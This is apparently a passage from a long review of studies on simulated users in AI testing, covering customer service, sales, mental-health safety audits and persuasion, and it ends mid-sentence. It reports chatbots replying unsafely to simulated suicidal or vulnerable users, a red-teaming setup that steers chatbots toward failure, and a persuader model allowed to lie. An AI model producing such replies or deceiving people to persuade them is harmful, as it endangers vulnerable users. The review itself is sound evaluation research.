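*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared human customers with simulated ones. Together, 451 US participants role-played all 165 tasks in three batches, each covering every task once. Then 31 language models played the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2, so a difference in its success rate should come from the customers.

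The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and did better with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%. If the 495 human conversations were independent, sampling error would be about four percentage points either way, so chance probably doesn't explain the largest gaps.

One task shows how a simulated customer can make the agent's job easier. The customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number. The human participant typed just "Daiki Johnson 80273", then had to try again with a user ID, and later couldn't say which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the name and postcode in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. It later confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in a single message. The person needed eight turns, and GPT-4o needed three.

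Across the study, only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did and was more than twice as likely to suggest a different approach. People were more likely to complain. Zhou and colleagues call the result an "easy mode" for agents.

### The User-Sim Index

To compare 31 simulators, Zhou and colleagues combined six scores into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100. Four scores cover conversation: communication style, how the customer gives information, how the customer seeks or expresses clarity, and how the customer reacts to errors. Each is an average over several measurements, such as the percentage of polite messages. For a measurement with value $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people, the Dice score is

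$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H} \times 100.$$

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, which gives

$$\frac{2 \times 15.3}{49.0 + 15.3} \times 100 \approx 47.6.$$

Its score for short messages is far worse, at $2/30 \times 100 \approx 6.7$. These scores compare averages across all customers. If 15% of real customers are always polite and the rest never are, a simulator that makes every customer polite 15% of the time still scores 100.

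The fifth score concerns the agent's success. Zhou and colleagues sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty and compute the expected calibration error,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{5} \frac{|S_b|}{N}\left|\hat p_{\text{sim}}(b) - \hat p_{\text{human}}(b)\right|,$$

where $S_b$ is the set of tasks at level $b$, $N$ is the number of tasks, and the two $\hat p$ are the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers. Suppose half the tasks are easy, and the agent succeeds in 90% of them with clones and 70% with people. On the hard half the rates are 40% and 50%. The overall rates, 65% and 60%, look close, but the calibration error is 0.15 because errors in opposite directions don't cancel.

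The sixth score measures how closely a model's answers to a survey about the conversation match people's answers. With $D_1$ to $D_4$ for the conversation scores and $E$ for the survey score,

$$\text{USI} = \frac{D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100(1-\text{ECE}) + E}{6}.$$

The first row below compares the batches of people with one another, so it shows what a good simulator could realistically reach.

| Who plays the customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction to errors | Survey | Calibration error | Index |
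|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 0.172 | 73.5 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 0.140 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 0.081 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of any simulator, 76.0. But the ranking depends on weighting all six scores equally, and a tester may care about only one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked near the bottom because it didn't talk like a customer, yet its calibration error was as low as the error between batches of people. GPT-5.1 sounded more human but had twice the calibration error. A chain that wants to know how often its chatbot will fail should look at calibration error first.

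UserLM, which Naous and colleagues trained on the user's side of real chats, did poorly here and sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. The agent being tested succeeded less often with UserLM and the study's three other models trained to simulate users than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions. A lower success rate with a trained simulator therefore doesn't by itself mean the simulator is more realistic.

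The survey also shows that τ-bench's reward doesn't measure customer satisfaction. People judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 unsuccessful or only partly successful. The reward could still be correct in these cases, because a customer may be delighted with a refund that the policy forbids. Having a model fill in the survey doesn't solve the problem, because GPT-5.1 rated the agent much more human-like than people did and gave higher ratings for willingness to use it again.

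Describing real customers' habits in the simulator's prompt can make some of its behavior more realistic and some less. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back, and show frustration after errors. Over 50 tasks, polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and signs of emotion became rarer. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error grew from 0.18 to 0.29. One prompt on 50 tasks isn't enough to establish whether prompting works, but the result shows that testers need to check the whole conversation again after correcting one habit.

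### Unequal fidelity across groups

A simulator can also resemble some customers more than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria do 18 τ-bench retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. The US participants were either white speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Most groups had about 40 participants, who each did four of the tasks.

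| Participants | Agent's success (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6 | 11.7 |
| US, AAVE | 39.4 | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1 | 14.5 |
| US, AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4 | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7 | 17.6 |

The difference between the two US groups remained after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The differences in success between countries could be due to chance. Because dialect and race coincide in the US sample, the study can't separate the effect of dialect from that of other differences between the groups. The oldest AAVE group also had only 22 participants. Still, a test with one standard simulated customer would have missed an 11-point gap.

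Seshadri and colleagues set the difficulty levels from five simulated runs per task and used the same runs as the simulated success rates. A task that failed in all five runs probably did so partly through bad luck, so it would tend to do better in new runs even with the same simulator. This must account for some of the calibration error they found when people succeeded in 30.8% of the tasks that simulated customers always failed. It can't explain the differences between groups, since the difficulty levels were the same for every group.

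The calibration error also combines errors in the average success rate with errors on individual tasks. The simulated success rate averaged 50%, so about half of the 20.3-point error for AAVE speakers reflects their lower success rate. In India, the simulated average was nearly right, but the simulation made some tasks look too easy and others too hard.

Conversations with simulated customers also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of those with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people. When the customer was a person, the conversation usually failed because the customer misunderstood something or only half followed an instruction. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would work on how the agent carries out requests and might miss that it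 can't cope with a confused customer.

Switching the model that plays the customer changes the result too. On all 115 retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Two chatbots' scores could therefore differ by about nine points just because their developers used different simulators.

Seshadri and colleagues also tried two changes to the simulator's prompt. Telling it to be less polite brought it closer to AAVE speakers and to participants from India and Kenya, but further from Nigerians and speakers of Standard American English. Giving it a typical name and a city reduced the calibration error for India by 7.9 points, left Nigeria's almost unchanged and increased Kenya's by 8.6 points. So giving a simulator a persona from the right country isn't enough to make it represent customers there.

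### Customers who decide not to buy

The participants in both studies had to pretend they wanted something, so they could be rude or vague but had no real reason to change their minds about returning the air purifier. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, argues that such studies can test how a simulated customer talks (communicative fidelity) but not how it decides (decision fidelity). RealUserSim has the same limitation. As Chen describes it, RealUserSim builds simulated users from 7,275 personas found in real chats and evaluates them on qualities such as style, mood and pacing.

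Chen instead used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and parents who were considering a Chinese matchmaking service for their adult children. In 793 of them the parent paid. At three points in a conversation, the simulator received everything said so far and a profile of the parent, and wrote the parent's next message. A judge model then placed both this message and the parent's real one on a scale: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding to buy (4). The simulator's error is the difference

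$$D = \text{simulated stage} - \text{real stage}.$$

The simulator is given the real conversation up to each point, so it reacts to the same words as the parent. In the main test, on 374 conversations, the average error was +0.09 for parents who eventually bought and +0.40 for those who didn't. Non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their real messages but 13.5% of the simulated ones, and considered buying in 21.9% of the real messages but 40.1% of the simulated ones. Where a real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated one asked about the price. The share of non-buyers' messages at the deciding stage stayed at 4.3%, so the simulator didn't add purchases.

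Simulated buyers were too keen early and midway through the conversation and not keen enough near the end. These errors partly canceled out, so the small average error made the simulation look more accurate than it was.

Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested, impatient or brief. The error for non-buyers fell to +0.10, but the error for buyers became −0.19. The difference between the two groups barely changed, from 0.30 to 0.29, and Chen concludes that a prompt can only move the problem from one group to the other.

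That conclusion is too strong, because even a perfect simulator of the population would show such a difference. Suppose that at some point half of the parents write "Tell me more" (stage 2) and later buy, while the other half write "Busy" (stage 0) and don't, and that nothing said earlier distinguishes the two groups. A perfect simulator would write each message half of the time, so its average stage would be 1. Its average error would be −1 for the buyers and +1 for the non-buyers.

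For many purposes, a better test is the average error over all customers, with buyers and non-buyers weighted by their real shares. On Chen's figures, this error falls from about +0.31 to +0.02 when the simulator is told it may lose interest. The default simulator was too eager, but the instruction may have fixed more of the problem than Chen acknowledges. It is still unclear whether the improved simulator would react correctly to particular sales tactics. The evidence comes from one company, and no human checked the judge model's labels.

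### Training against a simulated customer

Developers can use simulated customers to train an agent as well as test it. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries different responses, and training makes the ones that earn a higher reward more likely. If the simulator overestimates how well customers respond to a tactic, the error would only inflate the agent's score in a test, but in training it will make the agent use that tactic more often.

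Chen's data show how this could happen. After a sales pitch, the customer considered buying in 45.3% of real replies and resisted in 11.8%. With the default simulated customer, the figures were 75.2% and 5.6%. Suppose a developer gives the agent one point when the customer considers buying and subtracts one when the customer resists. A pitch earns an average of $0.453 - 0.118 \approx 0.34$ points with real customers but $0.752 - 0.056 \approx 0.70$ in simulation. If offering to come back next week earns 0.50 points in both settings, an agent trained on real customers would learn to make that offer, while an agent trained on simulated ones would learn to pitch. After a neutral question, by contrast, the share of customers who considered buying was nearly the same in simulation as in the real replies.

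This is a prediction, because Chen didn't train an agent. A developer could reward only completed sales instead of signs of interest, but then the simulated customer would have to decide whether to buy. Chen's study didn't run whole conversations, so it didn't measure how often the simulated customer would buy.

The same problem arises outside sales. If simulated patients nearly always mention their medicines without being asked, a pharmacy chatbot gains little by asking, and rewarding it for short conversations would teach it not to ask. It could then do very well in simulation but fail with Walter.

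### Agreement with human ratings, and passing as human

Simulated users have done better in other comparisons. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations in which people worked with one of nine assistants on a math problem or a document and rated the assistant afterward. GPT-4o then played the same users in separate conversations, and a model rated the assistants. The rank correlation between the human and simulated ratings was 0.61 for math and 0.55 for writing. When the simulator also had a detailed profile of each user, the correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70, and the simulation cost less than 3% as much as the human study.

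This is good evidence that simulated users can help compare assistants, with two qualifications. The researchers computed the main correlations over 27 groups of conversations, such as one assistant on problems of one difficulty, so the correlations are weak evidence about individual users. Also, each profile, including what the user did and didn't understand, came from the real conversation that the simulator was supposed to match, and a tester with a new product has no such conversations yet.

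In programming, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built *SWE-Together* from 109 recorded sessions in which developers worked with a coding agent. A new agent gets the developer's first request. After each of the agent's turns, a simulated developer either stays silent or sends a message, based on what the real developer wanted and when the real developer stepped in. Four annotators saw pairs of conversations, one real and one simulated, and chose the one they thought was real. They picked the simulated one in 46% of 312 judgments (95% interval: 40.5% to 51.6%). They couldn't reliably tell the two apart, although the interval allows for a modest ability to do so.

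Having a real developer to follow probably helped the simulated one. According to *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a later benchmark, SWE-Together chooses when to send the recorded messages but keeps their content and order. The simulator can't interrupt the agent while it works, and Wu and colleagues say the method suits clear goals better than open-ended ones. Within those limits, its ranking of seven coding agents was plausible, because the agents that solved more tasks also needed fewer corrections.

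But even if simulated customers pass as human, an agent may not succeed as often with real people. An annotator judges whether a conversation looks real, while a success rate depends on how often each kind of conversation happens. Suppose 20% of Walter's fellow patients mention their warfarin unasked, and 60% of their clones do. Both kinds of conversation look natural, so an annotator who doesn't know the real share has no reason to rate either as less realistic. If the chatbot never asks, 80% of the real patients are at risk, but a test with the clones would suggest only 40% are.

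The developer's manner can also affect the outcome. In an example from *SWE-DIVE* (2026), two believable simulated developers led a coding agent to different results on the same task. A vague developer led it to make broad changes that broke working code, while a fussy expert guided it to a correct solution. *UserSWE* (2026) warns that the choice of persona can substantially change a coding agent's measured performance. To establish that simulated developers produce the same outcomes as real ones, researchers would have to give the same agents to real developers and compare the results, which Wu and colleagues' annotation study didn't do.

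### Limits of the human comparison

The people in these studies are also only playing customers. Zhou and colleagues' participants weren't really returning an air purifier and lost nothing if the agent failed, so they may have been more patient than real customers, or quicker to give up. Their chat window also showed some of the agent's tool use, which a τ-bench customer normally can't see.

Quality control may also have made the participants seem clearer and more careful than real customers. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to discard conversations in which participants hadn't played their part properly. In a check of 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher considered acceptable. If the acceptable conversations it rejected tended to involve confused or careless participants, the remaining participants were easier to serve than real customers, and the study underestimated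 the gap between people and simulators.

In each of the two τ-bench studies, the human conversations used only one agent. Zhou and colleagues repeated the simulated part with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and five simulators, but didn't collect new human conversations. The simulators' ranking stayed much the same. The study also had only three human conversations per task. That is enough to compare averages over many tasks, but the observed success rate on any one task can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

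Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated customers to compare many agents, then having real people do a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. Testers can then check whether the agents rank in the same order with real people, and use the human results to correct the simulated ones. A pharmacy chain could recruit some of its customers, including older people who take several medicines, and let them ask about their real problems.

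## Simulated users at risk in tests of chatbot safety

Someone in a suicidal crisis can't safely try out an untested chatbot, because a bad answer could harm them. Human testers can pretend to be in crisis instead, but this is slow, and Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues warn in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) that such testers may rely on a few stock strategies. The case for simulated users is therefore stronger here than in customer service, where real people can always take part in a trial.

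Harm can also build up when each reply looks safe, as in Walter's weekly chats about his knee. Suppose Nadia, who has depression, asks a chatbot whether she can cancel on her friends and later whether she can skip therapy, and it kindly agrees both times. Weilnhammer and colleagues call this a Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loop, in which supportive replies reinforce the habits that keep someone ill. Their SIM-VAIL test checks for such loops.

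### Thirty profiles and nine chatbots

SIM-VAIL combines five psychological vulnerabilities with six intents. The vulnerabilities are depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. Depending on the intent, the user wants the chatbot to:

- confirm a harmful belief
- approve or help plan a risky action
- give reassurance that makes it easier to avoid something
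- become the user's main emotional support
- agree that the symptoms are nothing serious
- treat suffering or an extreme state as admirable

This gives 30 profiles. Nadia's combines depression with reassurance. The test then runs as follows.

1. Three psychiatrists on the team wrote the instructions for each profile. A user like Nadia cancels plans, skips therapy and keeps checking whether that is okay. The instructions forbid direct requests for help with self-harm, violence or crime.
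2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays the user through Petri, an auditing tool. Its instructions also tell it to steer the chatbot toward a safety failure while staying in character.
3. The conversation lasts at most ten turns, each with one user message and one reply. It ends early if the model playing the user decides that the chatbot has failed.
4. Claude Opus 4.5 scores the whole conversation from 1 to 10 on 39 dimensions, 13 of which concern mental health. Claude Sonnet 4.5 separately scores each turn without seeing the rest of the conversation.
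5. Each profile meets each of nine chatbots three times, which makes 810 conversations.

The chatbots came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. On overall concerning behavior, where 10 means clearly harmful, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, GPT-5 was next at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest score. Newer versions generally did better than older ones, except for Grok. Scores were highest with psychosis and mania and lowest with OCD, but they also depended on how the condition combined with the user's intent. Users with OCD mostly got safe replies, unless they wanted to depend on the chatbot or get help with a risky plan. Scores were significantly lower when the simulated user was a healthy adult with the same intents.

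Because Claude models played both the user and the judge, Weilnhammer and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 again with GPT-5 in both roles. Its score rose to 1.9, still below the other chatbots' scores, and they conclude that its lead didn't come from being tested by related models. But they compared its new score with the other chatbots' old ones, which might also have risen with GPT-5. The choice of judge probably made little difference, since GPT-5.2 scored the original transcripts much as Claude Opus 4.5 did. They would have to rerun all nine chatbots to find out whether the ranking depends on which model plays the user.

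### How risk changed during a conversation

Concerning behavior increased as conversations went on, and it increased fastest when the simulated user had mania or psychosis. Weilnhammer and colleagues found four typical patterns. Some conversations stayed safe, some got worse gradually, some went wrong almost immediately and stayed that way, and some recovered after a bad stretch.

They then tested what causes the increase. In 518 conversations, they rewrote the user message just before the first reply that scored at least 7, so that it put less pressure on the chatbot. The chatbot's new reply scored lower than a new reply to the original message. In another experiment, they kept the user's message and replaced the bad reply with a safer one. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies scored only about 0.4 points lower than in an unaltered copy of the conversation.

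The experiment with rewritten messages also affects how to read the main results. If a milder message from the same user gets a safer reply, a chatbot's failure rate depends on how often real people write the milder version. SIM-VAIL doesn't measure how often they do, and it instructed its simulated users to push for a failure.

### Simulated crises on companion apps

SIM-VAIL tested the underlying models, not the apps people use, which may add their own instructions, memory and safety filters. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested the public apps, including Replika and Character.AI, two companion apps that offer chatbots as friends or partners. On Character.AI, they used a "Best Friend", a "Therapist" and a "Bully Cheerleader" chatbot. They compared the companion apps with Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet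 5.

The team built six simulated users, from a girl of 13 to a widow of 68, using risk factors from a study of suicides in Singapore. Each user appeared in two versions, one thinking about suicide and one planning it. With ten conversations for each combination, this made 960 conversations of 20 turns. GPT-5.4 acted as the judge model and labeled every turn on three dimensions:

- **User risk:** how serious the user's situation is, on five levels from no risk to acting on a plan.
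- **Risk awareness:** whether the chatbot recognizes the risk, partly recognizes it or misses it.
- **Intervention:** which of nine harmful behaviors (red flags) and seven protective ones the reply contains. Agreeing that a situation is hopeless is a red flag, and giving a crisis line is protective.

At least five red flags appeared in 77% to 93% of the conversations with the companion chatbots and in 83% of those with Grok. The share was 36% for Gemini, 17% for GPT-5.5 and 10% for Claude Sonnet 5, although the last two still produced at least one flag in almost half of their conversations. GPT-5.5 averaged 3.0 flags per conversation when the user was thinking about suicide and 1.3 when the user was planning it, while Replika's average rose from 6.0 to 18.0. In one conversation, the simulated widow said she was about to act on her plan, and Replika in effect wished her a warm goodnight.

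A chatbot could recognize the danger and still respond unsafely. Grok recognized the danger in 85% of conversations but produced about as many red flags as Replika. The companion chatbots often listened sympathetically, but in conversations about suicidal thoughts they pointed the user to crisis help only 5% of the time, compared with 83% for the general chatbots.

The human check in this study covered only the definitions. Six experts mostly agreed with the descriptions of each risk level and behavior. Liao and colleagues report no check of GPT-5.4's labels against human ones. This matters most for the red flag "substituting professional care", whose definition two of the six experts rejected. This behavior also increased the most on companion apps between the two stages, from 2.02 to 5.77 flags per conversation. The team revised the definitions after the experts' feedback, but it is still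 unknown how many of these flags a clinician would have raised. Anyone who reads Replika's reply to the widow can see what is wrong with it without relying on GPT-5.4's labels.

### What the clinicians validated

Weilnhammer and colleagues did have people check their transcripts. They recruited 27 doctors in the UK and US, who gave 488 ratings of 375 exchanges. On a scale from 1 to 5, the simulated users' messages averaged 4.15 for realism, and only 1% of the ratings were "clearly artificial". The doctors' ratings of the chatbots' behavior correlated with the judge model's at 0.49. This looks weak, but two doctors who rated the same exchange correlated with each other at only 0.41. If the doctors' errors are independent, the judge's correlation with their shared opinion is about

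$$\frac{0.49}{\sqrt{0.41}} \approx 0.77.$$

The judge therefore seems to capture much of what the doctors agree on. A psychiatrist also scored 270 whole conversations, and his scores agreed well with the judge's, but he had helped write the profiles and built the test.

The doctors' ratings are weaker evidence than the phrase "clinically validated" suggests. Each doctor saw one message and one reply at a time, so the ratings can't show whether a whole conversation was believable or whether harm built up over it. None of the ten doctors who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist. The doctors judged whether they could imagine a real person sending the message, so their ratings don't measure how often patients send such messages.

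*VERA-MH* (2026), which presents another mental-health test with simulated users, advises caution about realism ratings in general because it is unclear what clinicians should compare the conversations with. Many clinicians know how patients talk in therapy, but people are usually more direct with chatbots. Weilnhammer and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users are "not empirically calibrated digital twins of real patients".

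### How simulated patients differ from people

Even if every simulated patient is plausible, the group can be unrealistic. *The Average Patient* (2026) shows this with standard questionnaires, such as one on how often a person has had each of nine symptoms of depression. Two people with the same total score can have different symptoms. One may sleep badly and have lost interest in everything, while the other feels worthless and can't concentrate.

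The researchers had 17 language models play patients with a given severity of illness and fill in the questionnaires, then compared their answers with those of real people who had the same total scores. In the range they examined most closely, at least 99% of the simulated patients had all of the first eight depression symptoms, compared with roughly half of the real people. Across the questionnaires, simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real respondents.

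Pretending to be ill doesn't necessarily produce this pattern. In an earlier study, students who faked the aftereffects of an injury to get money answered "not at all" about 0.9 times as often as injured students with the same totals. The models did so at most 0.37 times as often.

If every simulated patient has every symptom, a chatbot that assumes every symptom is present will pass the test. Basing simulated patients on real symptom profiles reduces this problem. When the researchers gave the models real people's answers to put into words, simulated interviews recovered half to two thirds of the variation in those answers.

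Simulated patients also behave differently from people as a conversation goes on. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in conversations about depression. The people averaged 18 words per message, and the simulated patients averaged between 64 and 319, depending on the setup. By about the third turn, many simulated patients had moved on from describing their problems, and they soon sounded more positive. More than 40% of the people were still describing theirs throughout the first 16 turns. But the human conversations were acted or crowd-sourced, because therapy transcripts are private, so this isn't a comparison with patients in treatment either.

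These errors can make a chatbot look more helpful than it is, if the simulated patients cheer up after a few messages, or more dangerous than it is, if they keep trying to make it fail, as SIM-VAIL's do. Without data from real patients, testers can't tell which error is larger.

A richer description of the patient may help. *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) builds simulated patients from 516 psychotherapy cases and a map of how each patient's problems affect one another. For example, anxiety might stop someone from talking about a problem, which leaves them more isolated and then more anxious. Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees interviewed the patients and found them more authentic, on average, than those of earlier simulators. The patients also varied more from one run to the next, which is useful for finding faults but doesn't establish that they vary in the same ways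 as real people.

### Finding a failure and estimating its rate

To show that a chatbot can fail, testers need only one conversation that a real person might plausibly have. Replika's reply to the widow shows that the app could send such a reply, even if nobody knows how many users would write what she did. Realism ratings are useful evidence for this kind of claim.

At least 518 (72%) of SIM-VAIL's 720 conversations with chatbots other than Claude Sonnet 4.5 contained a reply that scored 7 or higher. This doesn't mean that 72% of vulnerable users would get such a reply, partly because the test gives every profile the same weight, however rare it is among real users. Testers who know how common each profile is can correct for this, but they still won't know whether real patients push the chatbot as hard as the simulated users do.

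Weilnhammer and colleagues describe their results as a "risk floor", which suggests that the real risk is at least as high. Their method can't establish this, because a user who is trying to make the chatbot fail may succeed more often than a patient who isn't. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) goes further, recommending simulation as the main way to evaluate mental-health AI and treating simulated patients who get worse after poor care as effective detectors of harm. A simulated patient's decline can draw attention to a bad reply, but it isn't evidence that a real patient would get worse.

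Testers can estimate a rate from real conversations once a product is in use. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, did this for Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by the company where several of them work. They took 20,000 random conversations, and a judge model flagged 800 for possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash's separate safety classifier had already caught 456 of these. Clinicians read the rest and confirmed a risk in 80. The chatbot had given crisis information in 77 of those and failed to do so in three, all involving self-harm. The same three failures give very different rates:

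| Conversations counted | Number | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations in the audit | 20,000 | 0.015% |
| Those the judge model flagged | 800 | 0.38% |
| Confirmed cases that the classifier had missed | 80 | 3.75% |

Clinicians also read 600 random conversations without relying on the judge's flags. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash gave crisis information in all six. Stamatis and colleagues conclude that the failure rate across all conversations is probably below 0.5%. For people at risk, however, the evidence from this sample is only six conversations. The highest failure rate $p$ that is still compatible with no failures, at the usual 95% level, follows from

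$$(1-p)^6 = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 0.39.$$

This sample alone therefore can't rule out that Ash fails to give crisis information to more than a third of the people who need it. The audit also counted only missing crisis information, so it wouldn't have caught the kind of harm Nadia might suffer.

Real conversations contain things that testers might never think to simulate. One Ash user had invented a code of shapes and colors for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. When the user later wrote only in this code, the safety classifier didn't trigger.

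No published study appears to compare simulated patients' conversations with a chatbot to real patients' conversations with the same chatbot. Ash would be a good chatbot to start with, because its developers already have the real conversations. They could have simulated users talk to the same version of Ash, then ask clinicians to score both sets of conversations without knowing which set is simulated.

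## Simulated listeners in tests of AI persuasion

A chatbot can also harm people by changing their minds. Suppose the pharmacy chain's chatbot tries to sell Walter a joint supplement, and he doubts that it would help his knee. To measure how persuasive the chatbot is, testers can have a language model play Walter and rate, from 0 to 100, how much it agrees that the supplement would help. The chatbot then argues for the supplement, and the testers ask for the rating again. A clone used this way is called a simulated listener, and the change in its rating is the chatbot's score.

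Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, built a platform called PersuasionTrace that runs such conversations with both people and simulated listeners. It measures the change in belief in the persuader's direction,

$$\Delta = s\,(b_{\text{post}} - b_{\text{pre}}),$$

where $b_{\text{pre}}$ and $b_{\text{post}}$ are the listener's answers before and after the conversation, and $s$ is 1 if the persuader argues for the claim and −1 if it argues against it. The persuader argues for the claim if the listener starts at 50 or below, and against it otherwise. If Walter goes from 30 to 55, the score is 25. If he starts at 80 and the chatbot talks him down to 60, it is $(60-80)\times(-1) = 20$. Someone who starts at 95 can move almost twice as far as someone who starts at 50, so a fair comparison of persuaders needs listeners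 with the same starting beliefs, which testers can simply set in a simulation.

### What people reported after each message

A single score doesn't show when a belief changed, so Moore and colleagues also asked people for their belief after every message from the persuader. The persuader was GPT-5, which usually sent four short messages and was instructed that it could lie. The 255 participants each had one conversation. GPT-5 changed people's beliefs more than a control conversation on an unrelated topic did, such as whether dogs are better than cats. This was true in text and by voice, and for claims about a decision in the participant's own life, such as leaving a stressful job. However, the control group had only nine people.

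In one part of the study, 84 people discussed the claim that social media are making people stupid. Moore and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort their belief reports into two groups. In one group of 44 people, beliefs changed by about 4 points on average. In the other group of 40, they changed by about 44 points on average, mostly early in the conversation, and then drifted partway back.

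The 84 people moved about 23 points on average, which is typical of neither group. A simulated listener that always moved 23 points would match this average but behave unlike most people. But the algorithm would have produced two groups even if people differed only gradually. Moore and colleagues say that the groups mostly reflect how far people moved, and that establishing finer differences would take more data.

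### How the belief-network listener works

Moore and colleagues compared three simulated listeners. The plain listener is a language model given the claim, its starting belief, and instructions to reply as the participant and report its current agreement. The prompted listener is the same but also gets a list of related beliefs. The belief-network listener calculates its beliefs separately and uses a language model only to read the persuader's messages and write replies.

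The calculation uses a Bayesian network, a set of statements with links that specify how the truth of one affects the probability of another. For the claim about social media, the network includes the statements that constant use of feeds shortens attention spans and that digital literacy programs prevent such harm. After each message, the listener goes through three steps.

1. **Split the message into claims.** A language model picks out up to five claims. For each, it estimates which beliefs the claim concerns, whether it helps the persuader's case, and how much it relies on logic, emotion or the speaker's authority.
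2. **Update the linked beliefs.** The listener adjusts the probability of each belief that the message addressed, and the links carry the change over to the main claim.
3. **Write the reply.** A language model gets the updated beliefs and writes a short answer. Each listener is open to one style of argument, for example logic, and its instructions tell it to push back on the others.

For the second step, let $\phi_a$ be the force of claim $a$, given its style and what this listener responds to. Let $r_{a,n}$ be the claim's relevance to belief $n$, and $p_a$ its support for the persuader's goal, both from 0 to 1. Then

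$$f_{a,n} = \frac{\phi_a}{3}\,r_{a,n}, \qquad u_a = 2(p_a - 0.5),$$

and the update multiplies the odds on the belief by

$$LR_{a,n} = \left(1 + f_{a,n}\,|u_a|\right)^{\operatorname{sgn}(u_a)},$$

where the exponent is 1 for a claim that helps the persuader, −1 for one that hurts, and 0 for a neutral one, which leaves the odds alone.

Suppose the persuader makes a good argument that feeds shorten attention spans, with $\phi_a = 0.9$, $r_{a,n} = 0.8$ and $p_a = 0.95$. Then $f_{a,n} = 0.24$, $u_a = 0.9$ and $LR_{a,n} \approx 1.22$. A listener who was 50% sure that feeds shorten attention spans becomes about 55% sure. If the main claim is 66% likely when this belief is true and 34% likely when it is false, the listener's agreement with the main claim rises from 50% to only 51.6%.

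Gemini 3 Flash proposed the network's beliefs and links for each of 27 debate topics. Another language model supplied the probabilities by filling in survey answers for an imaginary American. The network therefore represents what language models expect people to believe.

### Results for the three listeners

| | Plain | Prompted | Belief network | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness (0–100) | 64.7 | 64.2 | 81.3 | 80.0 |
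| Movement under bare repetition, compared with GPT-5 (points) | +7.6 | +9.8 | −6.9 | not tested |
| Rank of bare repetition among six persuaders | 2 | 1 | 6 | not tested |
| Gap between arguing for and against (points) | 15.4 | 23.6 | 7.7 | not tested |
| Replay error (0–1) | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0.143 | 0.151 |

A judge model, GPT-5.4, read each conversation along with the belief reports and scored how human-like the listener was. It rated the belief-network listener about as human-like as the people, and the other two listeners much lower.

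The second row compares GPT-5 with a script that gives no arguments. At every turn, the script sends one sentence saying that the proposition is true, or that it is false. On average, the script moved the plain and prompted listeners further than GPT-5 did, but moved the belief-network listener less.

Moore and colleagues give an extreme example with the plain listener and the claim that governments should have the right to censor the internet. On a scale from 0 to 1, the listener went from 0.0273 to 0.0300 after talking to GPT-5, but from 0.0273 to 0.9200 after bare repetition. They label this a run in which the persuader opposed the claim, so the figures probably measure agreement with the persuader's side. On that reading, the listener started at 97.27 points in favor of censorship, and the scores are

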